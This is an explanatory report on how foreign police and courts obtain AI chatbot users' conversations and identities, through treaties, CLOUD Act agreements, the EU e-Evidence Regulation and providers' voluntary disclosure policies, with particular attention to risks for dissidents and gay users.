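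A letter rogatory is a formal request from a court in one country to a court in another. It usually travels through foreign ministries and embassies, which adds delay. The receiving country has no treaty duty to help, so any help it gives is out of courtesy or because it expects the same in return.

A country without a mutual legal assistance treaty can still get a warrant for chats, because section 3512 defines "foreign authority" to include foreign courts and prosecutors generally, as well as offices named in a treaty. The felony rule and the probable cause requirement still apply, so the main legal difference is that the United States can refuse a request without breaching an agreement.

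Another American statute, section 1782 of Title 28, lets a foreign court or an "interested person" ask a federal court directly for evidence. It is of little use for obtaining chats if the Stored Communications Act covers them. In the *Suzlon* case, a request for Hotmail messages under section 1782 failed because of the Act. If the Act does not cover chatbots, a foreign litigant might use section 1782 to seek prompts and replies without asking the Justice Department to apply for a warrant.

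### How long it takes

Good recent figures on how long mutual legal assistance requests take are hard to find. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in 2019 that a request can take "many months", depending on the country and the complexity of the case. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), an opinion article, puts the wait for evidence from abroad at "months or years" but gives no data. A widely quoted average of about ten months for requests to the United States comes from a panel that President Obama appointed in 2013, so it is dated.

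Figures on the volume of requests are no better. UNAFEI's *114th International Training Course*, from about 2000, records an American official's estimate that his office had around 6,000 requests open on any given day. That number included both extraditions and requests for evidence, incoming and outgoing. In a later speech, the Justice Department official Richard Downing described an "exponential rise" in demand for electronic evidence and said the United States received far more requests for such data than it sent. Balsillie Papers found little public data on processing times in Canada either.

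None of these figures isolates requests for AI chats. Providers' own reports may not help, because a warrant that the Justice Department obtains on Brazil's behalf reaches OpenAI as an American warrant.

Delay damages ordinary cases, because a suspect may have to be released or a trial may start before the evidence arrives. It also gives governments a reason to look for faster methods, including pressuring a company's local staff. But delay alone does little to protect a dissident, since prosecutors can still use a chat that arrives after ten months to convict her.

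### Murder, blasphemy and "fraud"

Dual criminality means that the conduct under investigation must be a crime in both countries. Many American MLATs don't require it for every kind of help, but section 3512 requires a version of it for search warrants. This version is stricter than usual because the crime must carry a possible sentence of more than a year, though it is enough for the conduct to be a crime under the law of any American state. For example, performing an abortion is a felony in Texas, so a foreign request about an abortion provider might meet the test even though OpenAI is in California.

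The São Paulo murder easily passes this test because killing a shopkeeper is a serious crime in both countries, even if they define or punish murder differently.

Suppose a prosecutor in Pakistan, where insulting the Prophet Muhammad can bring a death sentence, asks the United States for the chats of a student who used ChatGPT to draft an essay criticizing Muhammad. The First Amendment protects the essay, so no American legislature could validly make it a crime, and the request for a search warrant should fail.

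A Ugandan request for the chats of a man suspected of having sex with men should also fail, although Uganda punishes this with life imprisonment. The Supreme Court held in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) that American states can't punish private, consensual sex between adults, though a few still have sodomy laws. Dual criminality works well in both cases because each request has to describe the conduct, and the conduct is lawful in the United States.

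Dual criminality protects the man less if the Ugandan police already have a screenshot of the chat and want only the name on the account. The felony rule doesn't cover that demand, so he depends on the Justice Department refusing to help and on OpenAI declining to volunteer his name. If the provider were in another country that jails gay men, the conduct would be a crime in both places, and dual criminality wouldn't protect him at all.

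The harder case is a dissident whose government charges her with an ordinary crime. Suppose she runs an opposition website from exile, and prosecutors at home call this "terrorism". The label shouldn't matter, because an American judge has to consider what she did. If the request is based on articles she published calling for a general strike, it should fail.

But the prosecutors can also change the facts they allege. They might write that she collected donations for prisoners' families and kept the money, and attach a statement from a donor who says she deceived him. Taking money by deception over the internet is a federal crime with a sentence of up to 20 years, so the allegation meets the felony rule. An allegation that she raised money for a bombing would probably meet it too. Dual criminality depends on whether the alleged conduct is a crime, not on whether the allegation is true or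 why the government is making it.

Other checks have to stop this request. Probable cause requires some evidence, so officials can ask for bank records or a fuller account from the donor. They can also refuse if they think the case is political. The judge is less able to stop it, because the evidence comes from the foreign police and the dissident isn't there to dispute it. If the judge issues the warrant, a narrow description of the data might limit it to chats about the donations, but those chats could include her supporters' names.

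Several UN treaties on terrorism forbid countries to use the political-offence exception to refuse another country's request for help with offences the treaties cover, such as bombings. This stops bombers from escaping justice by claiming a political cause, but it also gives governments a reason to accuse their opponents of terrorism.

Governments have misused other forms of police cooperation in this way. *Unspoken Implications* (Robertson, 2025) cites the case of a Bahraini dissident whom Serbia extradited to Bahrain in 2022 after an Interpol notice, despite an order from the European Court of Human Rights. The case involved extradition rather than chat logs, but it shows that a court order may not stop a country from cooperating with a repressive government. Governments normally keep MLA requests confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a relabelled charge succeeds.

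### Requests to China

A foreign prosecutor who wants chats from DeepSeek has to ask the Chinese government. China has mutual legal assistance treaties with dozens of countries and signed an agreement with the United States in 2000. China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 governs the procedure. A designated body, such as the Ministry of Justice, receives the request and passes it to the authority responsible for that kind of case, which may be a court, the prosecutors, the police or the Ministry of State Security.

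The 2018 law lets China refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under Chinese law, if the offence is political, or if its purpose is to punish someone for characteristics such as religion, sex or political opinion. These grounds resemble those in Western treaties, though the officials who apply them answer to the Communist Party.

Article 4 of the same law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving evidence or other help in a foreign criminal case without the Chinese authorities' consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law contains a similar ban, and the Personal Information Protection Law repeats it for personal information.

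Under China's Data Security Law, a company that gives data to foreign authorities without approval faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), twice the maximum for refusing to give data to the Chinese police. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its licence.

Little is public about how often China approves requests. The American court in the Chinese banks case doubted that China would cooperate, but that case involved North Korean finance, a sensitive subject for China. China might be more willing to help with an ordinary murder case.

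The need for approval can also draw China's attention to a user. Suppose Kazakhstan asked for the DeepSeek chats of an activist who campaigns for Uyghurs in China. Both governments might want her punished, and Chinese officials would learn from the request whose account to read. American officials also learn about foreign investigations from MLA requests. Salgado considers this a benefit, because it lets the US government spot demands that conflict with its interests.

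### The Budapest protocol

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened in 2001, also provides for MLA. It had 82 parties by 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A party may refuse a request that concerns a political offence or would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

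The convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would create faster ways to obtain data from abroad. Most importantly for AI users, an authority in one country could directly order a provider in another to disclose "subscriber information", such as the name, address and payment details behind an account. Police would still generally need MLA to obtain the chats themselves, though the protocol adds quicker procedures for emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety.

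A country can require other parties to notify it when they send such an order to a provider in its territory. It can then tell the provider not to comply, on the same grounds that would justify refusing an MLA request. If the country doesn't require notice, the provider may be the only one to examine the order before it discloses the name.

Supporters argue that police need subscriber information in most online investigations, often just to find out which country a suspect is in, and that disclosing it is less intrusive than disclosing content. Sending each request through two governments also takes time that officials could spend on requests for content. The protocol has its own data-protection rules, and countries can opt out of some of its procedures.

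Robertson, of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, recommends that Canada not ratify the protocol. She argues that it gains speed by weakening safeguards, especially the requirement that an independent judge approve a disclosure beforehand. She also objects that Canada would have no say over which countries join later. Canada's federal privacy commissioner has warned of "significant privacy implications", and Ontario's commissioner fears that countries without democratic values could misuse the protocol.

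Robertson's objection is strongest for anonymous users. The protocol would change less for American providers, which may already give names to foreign police voluntarily, than for providers in countries whose law now requires a judge's order.

The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and still had fewer in mid-2025. By then, Serbia had ratified it and the United States had signed it. The Canadian government had introduced a bill that Canadian officials said was partly meant to allow ratification.

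### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a wider treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 95 signatories as of late September 2026, including China, Russia, Iran, Uganda, Britain, France and the European Union. Canada, Germany and India signed in 2026, but the United States has not signed.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime isn't in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and as of early November only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) also reports three ratifications.

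The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", not just hacking. It defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which includes gay sex in Uganda, where it carries a life sentence.

The treaty lets a country refuse to help if there is no dual criminality. As in American law, the test is whether the conduct is a crime in both countries, whatever each calls the offence. A country may also refuse in order to protect its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It need not help if there are substantial grounds to believe that the purpose of the request is to punish someone for their sex, race, language, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions. Sexual orientation isn't on the list, although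 the UN Human Rights Committee has read "sex" in another treaty to include it. If two countries already have an MLAT, its rules normally apply instead.

A gay Ugandan who has fled to Berlin and uses ChatGPT there gets the service from OpenAI's Irish company, so Uganda could send a request to Ireland if both countries ratified the convention. Ireland could refuse because his conduct is legal there. It might also answer that the chats are on American servers, since the article on stored data covers systems in the requested country's territory. He would be reasonably safe, but more because of Irish law and officials than because of the convention.

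The convention would make it easier to preserve data before anyone decides whether to disclose it. A country could ask another to preserve chats for at least 60 days, generally without having to meet a dual criminality requirement. A country that requires dual criminality for disclosure can reserve the right to refuse preservation too, but only for offences outside the convention's list and only if it expects the disclosure request to fail. Preservation can stop a user from destroying the chats, but it doesn't give the requesting government access to them.

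The convention also allows authorities to share information about crimes without a request, if their own law permits it. Information shared this way doesn't have to pass a dual-criminality test. The FBI's warning to Brazil about the man who wanted to hire a killer shows why police value such sharing, but a less careful government could use it to do a favour for an ally.

Supporters of the convention first point to delays in existing MLA. Diario Libre points out that a suspect can delete data with one click, and argues that rapid preservation and a 24-hour network of contacts would help investigators keep up. The Record reports that Ghada Waly, then head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, called the convention a "vital tool" at the signing ceremony in Hanoi. These arguments are convincing for fraud, ransomware and child abuse, especially in countries with few MLATs.

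The early ratifications suggest that cooperation would be less uniform than supporters hope. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child-abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Vietnam says it will carry out the convention on the basis of reciprocity and agreements with other countries.

Human rights groups, including EFF and Human Rights Watch, object mainly to the breadth of "serious crime" and to safeguards that leave so much to each government. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reports that critics still worry about sweeping rules on evidence-sharing, but it takes the many Western signatures as a sign that governments' own doubts have eased. That slightly overstates the change, since no Western country has ratified the convention. The convention doesn't force Ireland to help another country prosecute a man for being gay, and the greater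 danger is that two governments that both want to punish him will cooperate.

Some countries want to widen the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences about historical content. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and asked for evidence that existing laws leave a gap. If a country joined such a protocol and made "extremism" a crime at home, a request to that country for a dissident's chats could satisfy dual criminality without accusing her of another crime, such as fraud.

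## Agreements that let police order data directly from foreign providers

If a detective in London wants a murder suspect's ChatGPT conversations, a British order can go directly to OpenAI in San Francisco under an agreement between Britain and the United States. OpenAI may answer it without breaking American law. No American judge issues a warrant, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) notes that the US government does not review each request. Police in São Paulo cannot order the conversations directly from OpenAI in this way.

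The CLOUD Act extends American orders to data stored abroad and lets the US government sign executive agreements that allow police in one country to order data directly from providers in the other. The EU has its own system for orders between member states but no such agreement with the United States, so a French order for chats can require an American company to do something that American law forbids.

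### Lifting the ban

An executive agreement lifts section 2702's ban on giving foreign police the contents of chats, but only for orders that come from the partner country and meet certain conditions. It does not oblige the provider to comply. Under section 2523 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, any duty to hand over data has to come from the law of the country that issued the order. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) points out that some providers may decline, and police then have to use mutual legal assistance (MLA) instead.

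If American courts decide that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots, its ban on disclosing data to foreign governments won't apply to them, and no agreement will be needed to lift it. As far as that Act is concerned, a provider could then choose whether to comply with a British or Ugandan order for chats.

Before an agreement can take effect, the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's consent, must certify to Congress that the other country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. They must consider whether its government respects the rule of law, avoids discrimination, and protects free expression and fair trials. They must also consider its record on torture and arbitrary arrest, its cybercrime laws, and how it supervises the agencies that would send the orders.

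A government that jails people for being gay or for insulting the president ought to fail this test. But no court can review the certification, so the decision is largely political. Congress has 180 days to block an agreement by resolution, which the president can veto. The Attorney General has to renew the certification every five years to keep the agreement in force. The test applies to the country as a whole, and the American government doesn't have to repeat it for each order.

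### What police can ask for

An order must concern "serious crime", which section 2523 leaves undefined. Khoo and Robertson report in *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* that the British and Australian agreements define it as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must identify a specific person, account, device or similar target, which should rule out a demand for everyone who typed a certain prompt. It must be justified by "articulable and credible facts", and a judge or other independent authority must be able to review it before or during enforcement.

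These conditions are looser than the probable-cause standard for an MLA request, and section 2523 has no dual-criminality rule. It bars foreign governments from using an order to infringe freedom of speech, but doesn't specify which country's standard of free speech applies. In England, stirring up racial hatred carries up to seven years in prison, which meets the three-year threshold, but the First Amendment protects much of the speech this offence covers.

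The United States can declare an agreement inapplicable to any particular order, but only if it knows about the order. When foreign police send orders directly to providers, the United States loses the view of their investigations that it gets through mutual legal assistance (MLA), which Salgado values. A provider could tell the US government about an order. However, one unnamed company complained to the Justice Department that British secrecy rules restrict what it can tell the department about British practices.

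An agreement also can't require providers to be able to decrypt data, but this limit doesn't apply to a country's other laws. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Justice Department had told Congress that any British demands for weaker security would come under a separate British statute and so fall outside the CLOUD Act. Under that reading, the limit would not affect Britain's reported order to Apple.

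### Americans, Britons and everyone else

Foreign police may not use an agreement to target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, or anyone in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner abroad to get information about one of these people.

Nationals of other countries have no such protection. Suppose British police suspect two flatmates in Nairobi, one Kenyan and one American, of defrauding pensioners in Leeds. The police can use the agreement to order the Kenyan's chats from OpenAI, but they need MLA for the American's. Britain negotiated a similar limit on American orders, which can't seek data about people in Britain. Kenya has no agreement, so neither limit protects the Kenyan, although the police must still meet the conditions on serious crime and credible facts.

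The British agreement does require the police to notify the country where such a person is, unless notice would harm national security or the investigation, or endanger human rights. The human-rights exception matters to a gay man in Uganda, because the notice could expose him.

Section 2523 also forbids a government from issuing an order at another government's request or to obtain information for it. If Kenya asked Britain for a dissident's chats, Britain therefore couldn't order OpenAI to hand them over. The agreements also restrict sharing data that police obtained for their own case. Salgado describes a dispute in which the British side wanted more information before approving American requests to pass data from British providers to other countries.

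### 20,142 British orders

The Justice Department gave Congress its first report on the British agreement in November 2024, around the time it renewed the certification. By October 2024, about two years after the agreement took effect, Britain had sent American providers 20,142 orders. It had issued 20,105 of them under the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law, and most of those were wiretap orders, which capture communications as people send them. The other 37 were overseas production orders for stored data.

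American authorities sent British providers 63 orders in the same period, all but one for stored data. Salgado expected the imbalance because few British providers have customers around the world, most are phone companies, and the agreement bars American authorities from targeting their British customers.

British authorities may obtain stored conversations from American companies more often than the figure of 37 suggests. The Investigatory Powers Act lets an interception warrant cover messages already stored in a communications system, so some of the 20,105 orders may have produced old messages as well as new ones. Britain also continued to send MLA requests, which can obtain stored chats, at the same rate as before.

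The published figures don't identify the companies that received the orders, so the large total doesn't show that Britain is reading many chatbot conversations either. OpenAI reported only 13 content requests from all governments in the second half of 2024, so it probably received few of the British orders, unless secrecy rules kept them out of its count. A wiretap on a chatbot would be intrusive because it could capture a conversation before the user deleted it, but the figures don't show whether Britain has ordered one.

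Balsillie Papers compares the British total with the 4,507 wiretap orders that American police obtained in criminal cases in 2022 and 2023, although the United States has five times Britain's population. The comparison is rough because British intelligence agencies also use the Investigatory Powers Act, while the American figure covers only criminal cases. A suspect with accounts at three companies might also account for three British orders.

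Britain says that in the first half of 2024 the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of drugs, and helped identify 41 threats to life. These are real benefits if the figures are right. But the Justice Department's report doesn't give the share of orders that produced anything useful, and Salgado complains that nobody can tell what crimes the orders concerned or how many Americans' messages the authorities collected along the way.

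### Australia, Canada and the EU

Australia is the only country besides Britain that has such an agreement with the United States. It signed in December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and Australia Enter CLOUD Act Agreement*. In June 2025 Salgado thought the agreement was not yet fully operational, and companies' transparency reports suggested that Australia used it much less than Britain used its own.

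Canada announced talks in March 2022 and still had no agreement in August 2026. By then the talks had become linked to Bill C-22, a Canadian surveillance bill that had passed the House of Commons and was before the Senate. The bill would let the government order providers, including foreign ones that serve Canadians, to build and maintain surveillance capabilities, and let ministers keep such orders secret. It would also make providers retain metadata, the records of who communicated, when and how.

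Salgado (2026) argues in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* that the bill could keep Canada from reaching the agreement. In May, members of the US Congress warned Canada's public safety minister that the bill would endanger cybersecurity and the talks. The House of Commons then amended it so that providers would not have to create a "systemic vulnerability", but Salgado thinks the definition of that term leaves too much room for orders that weaken encryption.

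Robertson, one of the Citizen Lab researchers who oppose an agreement, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026) quotes her argument that the bill would "move the ball up the field towards a CLOUD Act agreement". Her view and Salgado's are partly compatible, because a bill can prepare Canadian law for cooperation with American police and still contain powers that Congress refuses to accept.

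According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*, the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on their negotiations in 2019 and resumed talks in March 2023. Participants in a May 2026 workshop told DFRLab that the talks had progressed substantially before the US administration changed in 2025 but were now frozen. A meeting of EU and US justice ministers planned for late June disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. DFRLab blames a wider loss of trust, especially over American demands for Greenland. Microsoft, which would benefit from an agreement, funded DFRLab's paper, though separate research published in June also found that the talks had stalled.

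### The EU's direct orders

Police in one EU country who wanted data from a provider in another used to have to ask that country's authorities for help or rely on the provider's goodwill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026 and lets them order data directly from the provider, wherever the data is stored. A French judge, for example, can send a "European Production Order" to a provider's designated office in Ireland. A provider with no office in the EU has to appoint a legal representative there to receive orders.

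The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. Penalties for failing to comply can reach 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

An order covers only data that the provider holds when the order arrives, so authorities can't use it as a wiretap. It must relate to a specific crime that has already happened, and a French judge can issue one only if French law would allow the same order in a domestic case. The rules vary with the data:

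| | Name, account details and IP addresses sought only to identify a user | Chats and other activity records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve the order | A judge or public prosecutor | A judge |
| Which crimes qualify | Any | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus some cyber, terrorism and child-abuse offences |
| Does the provider's host country receive a copy? | No | Yes, unless the crime and the user's home both appear to be in the country issuing the order |

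It is unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is an essential part of the service. Its preamble also appears to exclude services whose users can communicate only with the provider. That roughly describes someone using a chatbot alone, but it also describes someone backing up files to a cloud service, and the preamble expressly includes cloud hosting. ChatGPT saves conversations, files and memories, so police have a good argument that the Regulation covers it. They would have a weaker argument for a chatbot that kept no history.

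### The missing second opinion

When the host country's authorities receive a copy of an order, they have 10 days to object. They can refuse if the order would breach press-freedom rules or a legal privilege, or if it would manifestly violate a fundamental right. They can also refuse if the conduct isn't a crime in their country, unless it falls within a list of serious offences. The preamble says the Regulation should not prevent a refusal where there is objective reason to think the order is meant to punish someone for their politics, religion or sexual orientation.

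The exception for local cases weakens this protection for people whose own government is targeting them. If the government of an EU country wanted the chats of a critic who lives there, and accused her of a crime committed there, the Irish authorities would not get a copy of the order to OpenAI's Irish company. A judge in her own country would approve it, and the company would know little beyond what the order contained.

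The company could warn both governments if the order seemed to interfere with press freedom or a privilege. If it refused to comply, the other government would have to ask Ireland to enforce the order, and Ireland could decline if the order manifestly breached fundamental rights. So in her case the Irish authorities would normally examine the order only if OpenAI first raised a concern or refused to comply, and OpenAI would risk a fine by refusing.

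The Regulation requires the authority that issued the order to tell her about it without undue delay, although the authority can postpone this to protect an investigation. She can then challenge the order in her own country's courts. People whose chats Britain orders from American companies lack this advantage because existing executive agreements create no individual rights or remedies, as Khoo and Robertson point out.

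Authorities also can't use a production order to carry out an MLA request from another country. If Uganda asked France for help, a French judge couldn't use the Regulation to get a Ugandan exile's chats from a provider in Dublin.

### A French order to OpenAI Ireland

Ireland matters more to this system than any other member state because so many foreign technology companies have their European offices there. In March 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 countries that had not fully passed the laws requiring providers to name someone to receive orders. Ireland enacted its law late, on 15 July, about a month before the Regulation began to apply.

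Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon suspects a local man of burning down a warehouse and wants his ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's Irish company provides his service. If OpenAI has designated that company to receive orders, the judge can send it one directly, because arson is serious enough to qualify. OpenAI then has 10 days to produce the chats. The Irish authorities don't receive a copy of the order, because the man lives in France and the fire was there. If he lived in Brussels, the judge would have to send them a copy, and they could object.

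American law could still be an obstacle, because OpenAI stores some European users' data in the United States. It is unclear whether section 2702 prevents an Irish company from disclosing its own customer's chats when they are stored on American servers. The French judge could reasonably answer that the man's provider is Irish and that American statutes don't normally govern what an Irish company does in Ireland. That answer is weaker if only employees in San Francisco can retrieve the chats, because an American company would then be disclosing them, or at least carrying out a necessary part of the disclosure.

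### A French order to a company with no European office

Now suppose the man used a chatbot run by a Texas company with no European office but thousands of paying subscribers in France. The Regulation covers providers with a significant number of users in a member state, so the company has to appoint a representative in the EU, and the French judge can send the order to that representative.

The company can comply if the judge wants only the man's name and IP addresses, because American law lets it give non-content records to foreign police. But if the judge wants the chats, the Regulation requires the company to produce them, while section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act forbids it to, assuming the Act covers chatbots. France has no executive agreement with the United States that would lift this ban.

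The company can file an objection explaining the American ban. If the French judge still wants the data, a French court has to review the order. The court first decides whether American law prohibits the disclosure. If so, it weighs how closely the case is connected to each country, each side's interest in disclosure or secrecy, and what would happen to the company if it obeyed. The court should give particular weight to fundamental rights and national security. The company has to preserve the chats in the meantime.

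The facts in this case favour France, since the suspect, the crime and the victim are all there. The United States has an interest in making foreign police follow its procedures, but little interest in the Lyon fire itself. Even if the court upheld the order, section 2702 would still apply, so the company would have to choose between a penalty in Europe and a possible lawsuit in the United States.

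If the court lifted the order, French authorities could have the chats preserved and request them from the US government through mutual legal assistance (MLA). Most participants in DFRLab's workshop expected little from the court procedure, which has no fixed rule for weighing the factors and no case law. DFRLab expects companies facing the conflict to resort to MLA instead. The judge in Lyon would then be in much the same position as the police in São Paulo.

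An EU–US agreement would lift the American ban for qualifying French orders. It would also serve as the international agreement described in Article 48 of the GDPR when American police want data from Europe.

### The argument over more agreements

Salgado wants the United States to complete agreements with Canada and the EU and then consider a wider range of countries, some on stricter or more tailored terms. He reports that Canadian requests through mutual legal assistance (MLA) take roughly three to six months, and that Canada's intelligence service can't use MLA at all. He also warns that when governments can't get evidence, some require companies to store data locally or weaken their security, and some harass or arrest employees to make a company hand over data. An agreement gives a government with decent laws a legal way to get the evidence instead.

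Britain's experience supports only part of Salgado's case. Its police and intelligence agencies find direct access valuable. But Britain sends as many mutual legal assistance requests as before, and the agreement did not stop it from passing wider surveillance laws, as Salgado acknowledges.

Balsillie Papers objects that an agreement replaces the officials and judges who review MLA requests with a company's compliance team. It blames MLA delays on a lack of staff and money, and argues for fixing those problems rather than removing the review. Fixing them would be slower than Salgado's solution and perhaps harder than the paper suggests, since extra American funding in 2015 still hasn't cleared the backlog. The paper is right, though, that an agreement wouldn't stop American police from using the powers they already have over companies with data in Canada, and it would give them another way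 to get that data.

Khoo and Robertson's strongest argument concerns what counts as a serious crime. Performing an abortion in Mississippi, for example, can bring ten years in prison. Under an agreement like the British one, Mississippi police investigating a local doctor could seek her chats from a Canadian AI company without a Canadian official or judge examining the request. Under mutual legal assistance, Canadian authorities could refuse. Existing agreements ban discriminatory targeting, but the provider would have to notice the problem and be willing to object.

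Their fear that American police would use an agreement to spy on people inside Canada is harder to assess. The British agreement bars American orders from targeting people in Britain, and Canada would presumably demand the same. But section 2523 guarantees that protection only to Americans and people in the United States, so a Canadian's protection would depend on an agreement whose text neither government has published.

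The two sides are closer on one possible reform. Salgado suggests that foreign authorities notify the US government when they send an order, with a short period for objections in certain cases, as the EU does. The Canadian Bar Association wants Canadian authorities to review American orders and Canadian judges to authorise disclosure. Notice alone would preserve most of the speed police want and let someone other than the provider stop an order for a doctor's or a dissident's chats. It would do less for the Kenyan student in Nairobi, because the notice would go to the American government, which has no particular duty to protect him.

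## What providers disclose by choice

A provider may choose to help foreign police without a treaty request or an American warrant. American law allows this when the police want only non-content data and, to a lesser extent, when someone's life is in danger. Companies also report some users before any police force has asked. In all these cases the company's staff decide, often before the user knows.

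### What American law leaves to the company

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act does not bar OpenAI from emailing a user's name, payment details and IP addresses to the police in Cairo, even without an order, an emergency or any evidence of a crime. The main American limit on such disclosures is OpenAI's own privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish the company for breaking.

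The rule for content is tighter. A provider may disclose communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may disclose only communications relating to the emergency, so one suicidal message doesn't allow it to hand over three years of unrelated chats. A provider that acts on an honest but mistaken belief has still obeyed the law.

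The emergency exception for content allows disclosure only to a "governmental entity", a term that excludes foreign police. Read literally, it doesn't let a company send them the text of a chat, even to save a life. A company that wants to warn the French police takes less legal risk by telling the FBI, which can then tell the French. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, this limit doesn't apply, and the company could send the transcript directly to the French police.

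OpenAI's Irish company has less freedom to disclose names, because names and IP addresses are normally personal data under the GDPR and the company needs a lawful ground to give them to anyone, including the police. An Egyptian living in Berlin therefore has more legal protection against a request for his name alone than an Egyptian living in Cairo, whose provider is the American company.

### Foreign orders under the companies' own rules

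OpenAI's policy is stricter than the American statute. The company promises to release data to governments only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. It should therefore refuse an informal email request from the Cairo police.

If foreign police send a formal order, OpenAI's American company "may" answer it "in some cases". The order must be one that a company in the requesting country would be legally bound to obey, and answering it must be consistent with American law, human rights norms, and OpenAI's terms and principles. Otherwise the police have to use a treaty, an executive agreement or letters rogatory.

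Suppose a Ugandan magistrate orders OpenAI to name the person behind an account. The order is binding under Ugandan law, and American law permits the disclosure because a name is non-content data. OpenAI's decision therefore depends on human rights norms. If the order mentions homosexuality, OpenAI has a clear reason to refuse, because the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 1994 that criminalising gay sex violates the right to privacy. But the order might cite only an offence under Uganda's Computer Misuse Act. OpenAI's policy doesn't expressly require foreign police to describe the alleged conduct, as they must in a treaty request, so the employee reviewing the order would have to be suspicious enough to ask what the person is accused of doing.

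OpenAI's Irish company generally requires foreign orders to come through government channels. It answers a foreign order directly only as an exception, and any direct answer must be consistent with Irish and EU law.

OpenAI also promises to tell users about a government demand before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as when notice could endanger someone. A few days' warning may give a dissident enough time to find a lawyer or leave the country. But the policy doesn't specify which country's law can forbid notice, so it is unclear what OpenAI would do if the government seeking her data also ordered it not to tell her.

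Anthropic makes a similar promise of notice and says it will challenge requests that are vague or too broad. It also encourages agencies to ask the customer for the data directly. That suits a bank that uses Claude and has its own lawyers, but it would do little to reassure a person who fears a visit from the police. Anthropic's published principles contain no separate test for foreign orders.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* describes a 2026 policy that spells out Anthropic's power to share conversations with police without a court order, based on its own "good faith belief" that this is justified. The policy covers personal accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts, so the same person may have different protection at home and at work.

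Google, which runs the Gemini chatbot, has handled such requests for much longer. Its policy for governments outside the United States sets conditions much like OpenAI's, covering American law, the requesting country's law, international norms and Google's own policies. In its *Transparency Report*, Google says it tries to narrow requests for too much information and sometimes refuses to produce any.

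Chinese law forbids DeepSeek from giving data stored in China to foreign police without official approval, so it has less discretion over such disclosures than any of these companies.

### What a name and an IP address reveal

Police who ask only for non-content data may already have the content. Suppose officers in a country that jails gay men search a suspect's phone and find a screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation about meeting men. A friend sent it from an email address that doesn't contain his name. The officers guess that the friend used the same address for his ChatGPT account and ask OpenAI who owns it.

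If OpenAI answers, the name on the account may be enough to identify the friend. If he signed up under a false name, other records can still lead to him. A phone number leads to whoever registered the SIM card, and a payment card leads to a bank customer. An IP address usually leads to a local internet or mobile company, whose records may show which customer was using it at a given time. Mobile companies often share one address among many customers, so a single login may leave the police with a long list, but ten logins on different days will shorten it quickly. The police can compel the bank and the mobile company under local law, so they need foreign help only to get OpenAI's reply.

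Login records can also show how someone lives. Evening sessions from one IP address and daytime sessions from another suggest a home and a workplace. Two accounts that regularly connect from the same address at night suggest two people live together. A VPN, which routes traffic through another computer, can hide the user's address, but paying with their own card can still identify them.

American investigators used the same technique in the Maine case, and catching the administrator of child-abuse sites is a good use of such records. But the records would be just as useful to an officer looking for a gay man, and OpenAI would have to tell the two cases apart.

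For some services, the existence of an account is itself revealing. An investigator learns little from a payment to a general chatbot, but in a country that punishes apostasy, a payment to a chatbot that counsels people who are leaving Islam could endanger the user even if nobody reads a message.

### Emergencies, real and invented

In an emergency, police can ask OpenAI for data without a court order. They have to identify the officer, describe the danger, explain why there is no time for legal process, and show how the data would prevent the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case.

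OpenAI received one emergency request in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data in one case. That suggests its staff don't accept every claim of an emergency, though some requests may have failed because OpenAI had no matching account. Emergency requests then rose to 28 in the first half of 2026.

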